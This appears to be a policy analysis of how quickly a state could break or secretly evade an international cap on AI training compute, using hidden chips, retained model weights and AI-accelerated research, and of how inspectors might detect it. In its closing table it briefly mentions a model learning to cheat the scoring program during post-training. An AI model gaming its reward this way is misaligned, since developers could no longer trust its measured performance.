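There is little evidence for this at the scale of Astra's probable run. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23, which is still ten thousand times smaller than that run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of four to eight times a year from Meta's LLaMA models, but it had too little data to test for an effect of scale and assumed there was none. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

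This dispute matters for a cap. If most gains come from applying known methods at larger scale, a ban on large runs would slow the fall in the compute requirement. It would also make the remaining progress harder to see, because a new method might show only a small benefit in permitted runs and a much larger one in a forbidden run. If better data is the main cause, the requirement would keep falling under the cap, since people can improve data without large runs. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, so a breakout estimate made at the start of an agreement needs regular revision.

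### Merging a country's chips

A state that breaks a cap can also use more chips than its largest developer has. Governments own few of these chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a field dominated by large American companies, in which traditional supercomputing powers such as Germany and Japan play marginal roles. A government in a hurry would therefore have to requisition chips or pay for them.

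Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's share. These developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so a government could look beyond them for more. It would need to approach only a few owners, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total, by Epoch AI's count.

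A state gains more by diverting chips from other work than by merging companies. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its customers, and much of the rest went to experiments. Astra used about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A state that put all 6.1 million H100-equivalents into one run would have about 24 times as many as Astra used.

A single training run could not use all of the five developers' chips well, because the chips are in many places and Google's run different software from Nvidia's. Epoch AI's report on scaling assumed that a company could bring together only 10 to 40% of the existing supply for a distributed run. That share of the five developers' chips is 0.6 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would take 12 to 47 days to perform 10^27 FLOP.

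*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) is the most detailed study of such a merger. Berg and Ho imagined an American government project that consolidates private compute and spends up to 0.8% of GDP a year (about $244 billion at 2025 prices), the share that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. They assumed ample political support, three years of purchases, 40% utilisation and a 100-day training run. By the end of 2027, the project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents and could do a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. Merging the existing chips without any extra spending would bring scaling forward by about a year.

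Berg and Ho were studying a race, so the project would still have to buy most of the 27 million chips they count. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and they warn that experiments and trial runs take time that money cannot easily shorten. GPT-4.5 took longer to train than OpenAI expected, and a jump of three orders of magnitude would be much harder.

The stock has grown faster than Berg and Ho foresaw. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 10 to 15% of the compute in operation worldwide, which implies a total of 12 to 17 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the United States holds the 72% share that Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives for compute delivered since 2022, it will have 22 to 33 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. This is only a calculation from rounded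 figures, but it suggests the country is reaching Berg and Ho's 27 million about a year early and without a national project.

Their power estimate has proved less accurate. They assumed that chips would become 40% more energy-efficient every year, and calculated that the 27 million would need 7.4 gigawatts. Abilene has 824 megawatts for its 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and at that rate 27 million would need about 22 gigawatts. No site has close to that much power, so a training run on the whole stock would have to link many data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that ten gigawatts of chips spread over many sites could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation.

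A state with that many chips could finish the main run quickly, so other work would take most of the time. Even a tenth of 27 million H100-equivalents would perform 10^27 FLOP in 11 days. That shortens the total from two months to about six weeks in the fast case above, and from six months to about five in the middle case, where connecting chips, experiments and testing take most of the time.

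## Secret violation with hidden chips

A sneakout is slower than an open breakout because it relies on the few chips that escaped the count rather than a party's whole chip stock. But others may take years to notice a sneakout, while they can begin responding to an open breakout almost at once.

The table below applies the training-time formula to both routes, for a final run of 10^27 FLOP. The last two columns add time for experiments, assuming the final run takes 23% or 10% of the project's chip time, as in Denain and Wu's figures. Neither column includes the time needed to connect chips and test the model.

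| H100-equivalents | Final run | Whole project, 23% share | Whole project, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 4 months | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 8 months | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 3.4 years | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 34 years | 79 years |

If a party with a million declared chips and 100,000 hidden ones starts an open project and a hidden project on the same day, the open one finishes about three years sooner. The hidden project can finish first only with a head start of that length, which it may well have, since it can begin on the day the agreement takes effect or even earlier.

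The bigger difference is how much time others have to stop the project. In the earlier response example, governments with a settled procedure needed two and a half months to decide and act, and governments without one needed eight. If an open breakout took four months, the faster governments could stop it, but the slower ones would act too late. To stop the hidden project with 100,000 chips, the slower governments would have to detect it within about 2.7 years, because they need another nine months for attribution, decision and action. With 500,000 hidden chips and the higher share, the project takes only eight months, so the slower governments would be too late even if they detected it on the first day.

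Heinonen's mixed route for Iran has an equivalent in AI. A party could run its experiments on 100,000 hidden chips for a little over two and a half years, then do the final run on a million declared chips. The visible part would last about a month, which is too short even for the fast response. Separate estimates for breakout and sneakout would not cover this combination.

### How many chips could escape the count

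Nobody knows how many chips a determined state could hide. A researcher at MIRI guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that inspectors find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. This range is too wide to establish whether hidden chips are dangerous, because in the table 10,000 chips are no threat and 500,000 are enough to finish in under two years.

The most detailed estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A, and its supplement on covert projects. The group estimated that a competent Chinese diversion effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that the project is detected. These figures are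 from the July version, as quoted in reader comments on AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A*.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, and the median to 0.75% of the total.

A different figure, 98.5%, has spread more widely. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could track down that share of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is almost exactly the top of the group's interval, so 98.5% describes a pessimistic case. The median implies about 99.25%. Rodriguez and Cox give about 99%, but they mean the share of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare, and chips outside those centres are not necessarily hidden.

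The estimates from MIRI and AI Futures Project are closer than they look, because they refer to different years. The world probably has about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. 0.1 to 1.4% of that total is 40,000 to 560,000 chips, which is not far from MIRI's guess.

### What chip smuggling reveals

Some real-world evidence on untracked chips comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

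Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates with more weight on the first. The combined median is still closer to the second because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them pulls the median up.

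The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, guided by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its 90% range for this share is 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. The same evidence implies eight times as many smuggled chips if the share is 10% than if it is 80%, and Epoch AI says it cannot confidently choose between those rates.

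Most of the evidence also comes from a few large cases. Allegations about employees of the server maker Supermicro and about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90% of the 282,000. Looking elsewhere, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, whereas the Supermicro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion.

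Two earlier estimates are broadly in line with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 103,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 159,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 through 2025. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

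Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. That is about 2% of the world's stock at the time, more than the 1.4% at the top of the range in *AI 2040*. But the smugglers only had to evade the American authorities. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so many of them are probably in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could count them. An agreement would also give inspectors access that American investigators never had.

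These differences are less reassuring if the Chinese government is the violator, since it could leave smuggled chips off its declaration. China also makes some AI chips itself, which American sales records do not cover. The smuggling estimate is therefore good evidence that supply records have large gaps, but weaker evidence of how many chips a state could hide from inspectors. An inventory of China's chips based only on legal sales would probably have missed several hundred thousand.

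In his popular account of Plan A, Alexander mistakes an estimated share of the world's compute for a share of China's when he writes that the United States could be confident of tracking at least 98.5% of China's chips. Epoch AI's figures put China at roughly 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so 1.4% of the world total would have been about 15% of China's own stock.

### Why the covert project in *AI 2040* takes over a decade

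In one branch of the scenario, China signs the deal and runs a covert project anyway. The project would need until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and until about 2044 to build superintelligence. The deal is fully in place in early 2030, when an unrestricted race would have needed only about another year. One reader asked why a year of work should take the covert project more than ten years.

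AI Futures Project answered that the covert project has far too little compute. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research and development. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the scenario's team estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal.

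The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same slowdown applies to each further factor of ten, a thirtyfold cut makes it about 14 times slower. Work that would have taken one year then takes about 14, which fits the scenario's dates.

Under the same rule, the time needed varies considerably with the number of hidden chips. If 500,000 chips are a thirtieth of the compute a leading developer had, that developer had 15 million chips. The table shows how long a covert project would take to do one year of that developer's work. These figures are calculated from the group's rule of thumb, and its full model may give different results.

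| Hidden chips | Share of world stock | 3.5× slower per tenfold cut | 6× slower | 8× slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |

The conclusion of more than a decade therefore depends on assuming 500,000 chips, a third of the group's own median. With the median of 1.5 million chips, the central estimate is six years. For the 1.5% of chips that escape tracking, Alexander gives a delay "somewhere north of a decade", but the rule gives about three and a half years.

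The scenario also assumes that the covert project gets little help from new algorithms, even though Plan A calls for "total research transparency". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as a rule that everyone can see anything one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. Under that rule, a covert project could read all of it too.

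AI Futures Project responds that a covert project would find few new algorithms to read about. Under Plan A, permitted progress comes mostly from adding compute, which a covert project cannot copy. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that their rivals get free, and regulators would ban some of it. One commenter reported that a member of the team had conceded on a podcast that limiting new algorithms would depend mostly on regulation.

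Another commenter doubts that regulators can do much about algorithmic progress, and guesses that regulation could slow it by a factor of two at most. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a harmless-looking paper about training data, and its model turns out to be subtly smarter. Other companies copy the method before officials have agreed on what happened.

That would not be enough to preserve the scenario's conclusion. If better methods cut the compute requirement threefold a year, they make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips in about three years, or about six at half that pace. At Ho's central estimate of a tenfold cut each year, they take about one and a half years, or about three at half that pace.

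These times assume that the new methods work with the hidden project's limited compute. One commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and in Gundlach's experiments the largest gains also grew with scale. But MIRI cites early research suggesting that developing and testing about two-thirds of recent innovations required less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. A covert project could find some improvements like these itself, though it might need much more compute to check that they work in a large model.

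A more speculative objection is that a project might discover an entirely new, brain-like algorithm and then need no more chips. A reader calculated from an estimate of the human brain's computing speed that the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brains' worth of operations. The scenario's team replied that such sudden improvements are rare at low levels of compute, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. Those points justify a low probability, but an agreement that lasts into the 2040s would give researchers many more years to look for such an algorithm.

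The scenario's deal starts before AI can automate coding, and the group considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts later. The slowdown multiplies the development time that remains, so if a leading developer were six months from the endpoint when the deal began, the 14 years would become seven. With three months left, it would be three and a half years. MIRI also wants an early agreement, because it expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

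The scenario's team estimated a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. By these estimates, the agreement is much more likely to fail through open collapse than through a successful sneakout.

In the scenario, the covert project is not worth attempting because its chance of success is low. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain by signing and cheating even if the project never succeeded, because the deal would slow the United States. China would lose that gain if discovery of the project ended the deal, so the objection is weaker the more likely discovery is.

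### How the chance of detection builds up

A project that takes many years has to avoid discovery in every one of them. If the chance of discovery is *p* each year and does not depend on what happened before, the chance of staying hidden for *n* years is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Several weak sources of evidence can add up to a useful annual chance. MIRI's list includes audits of chip suppliers, analysis of satellite images and power use, inspections, and whistleblowers. Suppose that in a given year these have chances of 4%, 5%, 3% and 4% of exposing a covert project. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the sources succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them miss it is:

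0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85

The annual chance of detection is therefore about 15%. The table shows the chance that a project stays hidden at this rate, a lower rate and a higher rate. The durations come from the central estimates for 3 million, 1.5 million and 500,000 hidden chips.

| Annual chance of detection | Hidden for 3.5 years | Hidden for 6 years | Hidden for 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
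| 5% | 84% | 74% | 49% |
| 15% | 57% | 38% | 10% |
| 30% | 29% | 12% | 1% |

A larger hidden stock of chips lets a violator finish sooner, which leaves fewer years in which to be caught. But it is also easier to find because it uses more power and involves more people, so the annual chance of detection would not stay the same across a row.

The formula overstates the chance of detecting long projects if some are much better hidden than others. Suppose that half of all covert projects face a 2% annual chance of detection and the other half 28%. The average is still 15% in the first year, but the chance that a randomly chosen project stays hidden for 14 years is 38%, compared with 10% in the table. Inspectors soon catch most of the poorly hidden projects, so a project that has survived for several years is probably one of the well-hidden ones.

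The table also counts discoveries that come too late for a response, which would be those in the last nine months of a project if governments need nine months to respond. That period hardly matters in a 14-year project, but it is more than a fifth of a project that lasts three and a half years.

Supplier records can show that chips are missing, but not where they are or what they are being used for. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A gap like this gives investigators a reason to look further.

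Satellite images and power data can reveal a large undeclared site. They are less effective at finding small sites, and developers can spread training across many of these with some loss of speed. Inspectors can establish what a known site contains if the agreement gives them access.

People may be the hardest part to conceal. A covert project needs skilled researchers, and MIRI thinks the critical ones are few enough for inspectors to track. One commenter on *AI 2040* put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%, though this is a personal guess about a world that has already dismantled its chip industry.

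Evidence found later can also expose earlier violations. Catching a repeat smuggler can reveal past shipments, which Epoch AI gives as a reason investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades. Even when such evidence comes too late to stop a model from being developed, it helps governments punish the violator and correct their estimate of the hidden chip stock.

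A covert project also becomes harder to sustain over time because its chips wear out. A commenter on *AI 2040* recalled that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project with no new supply would run out of chips about a third of the way through. MIRI also expects hidden stocks to shrink but knows of no good estimate of how long the chips last. Another commenter expects the stocks to shrink for social reasons too, as leaders change, staff leak information, and owners sell chips to buy-back programmes.

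AI Futures Project goes further and expects better technology to rule out a covert project almost entirely by 2040. It counts on reliable lie detectors and on methods that let inspectors audit AI systems without seeing private data. But one member of the team thought there was only about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would appear in such a world, so a breakout estimate made today should not depend on them.

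Meanwhile, governments would know less and less about how far a hidden project might have got. MIRI discusses a proposal for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a violator could have hidden. This would replace some of the guesswork in the estimates above with measurements. It would also require the dangerous research that the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI's researcher takes no firm position on whether that is worth the risk.

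## Gaining capability from models that the cap leaves in place

A cap on large training runs leaves existing models in use, so a violator can build on one instead of training from nothing. A model's weights store the work of training, much as enriched uranium stores the work of enrichment. In the earlier estimate, a million H100-equivalents would need 46 days to train a model on the scale of Astra, and the first large run would take half of that. A party that still holds the model from that run can skip those 23 days, or nearly eight months if it has only 100,000 chips.

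### How an existing model gets better

The first large run, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then improves the model in a loop. The developer collects tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the program scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to success more likely, and the developer moves on to harder tasks. In other kinds of post-training, the model learns to imitate good answers from experts or from a stronger model.

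Two further methods need no training run because they leave the model's weights unchanged. The first is to use more computation per answer, either by having the model write out a longer chain of reasoning or by having it produce many answers, from which a program picks the most common. The second, scaffolding, gives the model tools such as a search engine, a place to keep notes, or copies of itself that divide up a task and check each other's work. Both methods use more chip time whenever the model runs.

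The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually full figures for reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company started from the pretrained weights of DeepSeek-V3 and used reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share the model solved at the first try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7% without more training. The reinforcement learning took 512 chips a little over eight days, or about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million to train V3. A cluster of 16 such chips, about the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would need almost nine months for the same training, even if the model fitted into its memory.

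A maths competition is a favourable test because a program can check every answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a broader 2025 calculation that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the post-training methods they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase. The share due to scaffolding is harder to isolate, since developers usually improve a model and the software around it together.

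Another comparison comes from a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that a limit on this loss would be incomplete because the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is a composite index that Anthropic uses internally.

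| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published how much compute that took. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A cap that counts only pretraining FLOP has the same weakness, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft also limits further training of existing models.

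### Where the gains might level off

Nobody has yet shown where these gains stop, but there are reasons to expect them to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, uses tests by the independent evaluator METR of how long a task an AI model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. That length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The forecast was for slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute. A developer can multiply its compute for reinforcement learning by moving chips from other work only while that share is small. After that, this compute can grow only as fast as the chip stock, which a cap may hold fixed.

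Progress could also stall outside maths and programming. The think tank IFP warns that skills learned on tasks with checkable answers may not transfer to messier work. This matters less if the goal is a model that automates AI research, because much of that research is programming, and more if the goal requires judgement about politics or war.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite a limit on pretraining loss. If they are right, a cap that stops only large pretraining runs adds nothing to breakout time for a party that already has one of these pretrained models. However, they say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better pretraining.

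The date of the cap matters more than it did a year ago, because pretrained models have recently been improving much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, delaying a cap by one year gives developers as much extra pretraining progress as a seven-year delay would have before. Breakout time would not necessarily shrink sevenfold, because loss does not translate directly into dangerous capability.

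### Can chip limits restrain the research itself?

Developers could spend their time under a cap looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an algorithmic overhang, a stock of methods that developers have discovered but not yet used. A company that broke the limit could apply these methods all at once and might return close to its original pace. Other actors could also steal the methods or learn them from a leak.

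Chip limits would prevent this only if discovering methods takes many chips. On this question, MIRI cites Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier versions they built on. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the FLOP used in its experiments and the computing speed of the hardware.

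This is the source of MIRI's figure that 16 H100s would have been enough for about two-thirds of the innovations. About the same share used less than 10^22 FLOP. A limit of 8 H100s would have allowed around half. The transformer was among the innovations that needed the least compute, with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP of experiments on hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 could repeat those experiments in 28 hours, and 16 could perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. Most of the innovations in the catalogue would therefore have been possible on a cluster that Scher and colleagues' agreement leaves unmonitored.

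Several of Barnett's caveats suggest that the true requirements are higher. Papers report the experiments that worked and leave out most of the failures. Researchers often test a method only in small models, and others later use far more compute to confirm that it works in large ones. The catalogue also excludes secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google and all innovations in post-training, which may need less compute or more. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully and look for different kinds of improvement.

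Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold each year, and the computing speed of the hardware about doubled each year. If those trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A 16-chip limit would then restrain research much more than the historical share suggests, unless researchers find ways to use less compute.

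The main reply to Barnett's result is that someone must still show that a method works at scale, because small runs can understate its benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that a method might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a limit on compute could keep anyone from discovering it. Scher and colleagues' draft tries to exploit this need for large runs. Developers would submit their code for any monitored run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check it against a list of approved methods. A new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

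That check would hinder a party that was still pretending to comply, but a party with a million declared chips could start testing new methods on them the day it openly left the agreement. It could spend the first weeks finding out which ideas that had already worked on small clusters still worked in large models. A hidden project would have to run those tests on its own chips, so the need for scale slows a sneakout more than a breakout.

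Economic models do not settle how far AI researchers could make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies. In the first, research labour can readily replace compute. In the second, which assumes that useful experiments must keep up with the size of the largest models, extra labour is almost useless without more compute. The paper's data on both compute and wages were limited. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, or cut it by about 45% if the number of researchers kept growing as before. But its main model assumes the disputed point, that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments.

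*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies another possible bottleneck, the compute needed to run AI researchers. A cap that lets people keep using existing models leaves plenty of this compute in place. A violator could switch the chips that serve customers to running AI researchers without installing anything.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the highest figures for AI's part in its own research. Its September 2026 paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

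Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since Claude's own part takes time and needs checking.

Direct estimates of the speed-up are close to a factor of two. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic's own view in its August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic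 Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Part of this increase may reflect growth in chips and staff. Outsiders cannot check the finding in detail because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, which Anthropic removed. The evaluators also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

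By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the company's long-run trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own, as *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes. His account could be true even if progress stays on trend, because AI might do a growing part of the work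 while each further improvement takes more work than the last. But an interview about a successful series of products is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Measurements of the whole field also disagree. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. This evidence makes a doubling of research speed at one company plausible but does not yet show a similar speed-up across the industry.

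### Why the best retained model matters

A retained model shortens breakout time in two ways. It leaves less work to do, and it may do part of that work itself. Suppose researchers without AI help would need 24 months to reach the endpoint from an older model and 12 months from a newer one. The older model speeds up their research by a factor of 1.5 and the newer one by a factor of 2. These numbers are invented:

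older model: 24 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months

newer model: 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months

If neither model sped up research, as Google's October finding would suggest, the times would be 24 and 12 months. The disputed speed-up therefore changes the time by six months for a party that keeps the newer model. The example also assumes a constant speed-up, but a violator would use each improved model to build the next.

Negotiators could offset a better model with fewer chips, much as they traded centrifuges against uranium in the talks with Iran. In an illustrative example from the September 2026 proposal to model an AI pause on the Iran agreement, keeping GPT-6 under a given chip limit might leave the same breakout time as keeping Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 under a limit twice as high. Nobody has measured how much lower the limit for a better model would need to be.

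### Deleting or locking up weights

The same proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The authority overseeing the pause could then order further deletions. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, for instance, the authority could consider deleting the best permitted model and falling back on a weaker one.

Deletion forces a violator to repeat the training. A violator that still knows the method would need about 46 days to retrain a model on the scale of Astra with a million chips, or about 15 months with 100,000. Deletion therefore adds little to the breakout time of a party with a large chip stock, but much more if the agreement also cuts that stock.

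Deletion of a model is also hard to verify. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a developer erase known copies, but cannot prove that no others exist. A hidden copy would be particularly valuable to a covert project, which has too few chips to repeat the pretraining quickly. Some of a model's abilities can also survive without its weights, because a developer that saved enough of the model's answers could train another model to imitate them.

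Locking up the weights would let people keep using the models. Developers could keep the weights encrypted inside monitored data centres, with the keys divided between the parties so that none could copy a model alone. This would help against sneakout if nobody had made a copy beforehand. It would help against an open breakout only if a government that seized a data centre still could not access the weights. That level of security needs preparation, and IFP recommends that American agencies first agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility.

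Neither measure works on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thousands of people may already have copies, so a violator could still start from the best open model after any deletion. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The lag therefore depends on the skill being tested, and it would be longer if measured against the stronger models that developers have not released.

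Deleting every closed model on sale would thus set a violator's starting point back by roughly three to seven months of progress at the current pace. A violator with fewer chips would take longer to make up the difference. If AI Futures Project's rule of thumb also applied here, a party with a tenth of a leading developer's research compute would need six times as long, or 18 to 42 months. But the delay disappears if developers publish better weights before the agreement takes effect, so a plan to delete closed models would also need an early halt to new open releases.

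## Whether the know-how survives a pause

A developer that deletes a model still employs the people who trained it. If they could repeat the work after a pause of several years, a violator's breakout would take only as long as the computing itself, but it would take longer if they had to relearn how to do the work first.

Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study the sociology of technology, distinguish two kinds of knowledge in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*. Explicit knowledge is information that words or symbols can express, so people can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. It spreads mainly when people work together.

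An AI developer's explicit knowledge includes papers, training code, logs of past runs, and model weights. All of it is digital, so it can be copied without loss. The tacit knowledge is mostly judgement. Nobody has measured how much each step of training depends on tacit knowledge, so the division below is only a rough guide.

| Step | Written down | Mostly tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | The data and the code that filters it | A sense of which data will help |
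| Experiments | Results of earlier tests | Choosing what to test, and guessing which gains will last in a large run |
| Main training run | Code, settings and logs | Telling a passing fault from one that will ruin the run |
| Running the chips | Manuals and monitoring software | Finding a bad chip or connection quickly |
| Post-training | Tasks and scoring programs | Noticing that a model has found a way to cheat the scoring |

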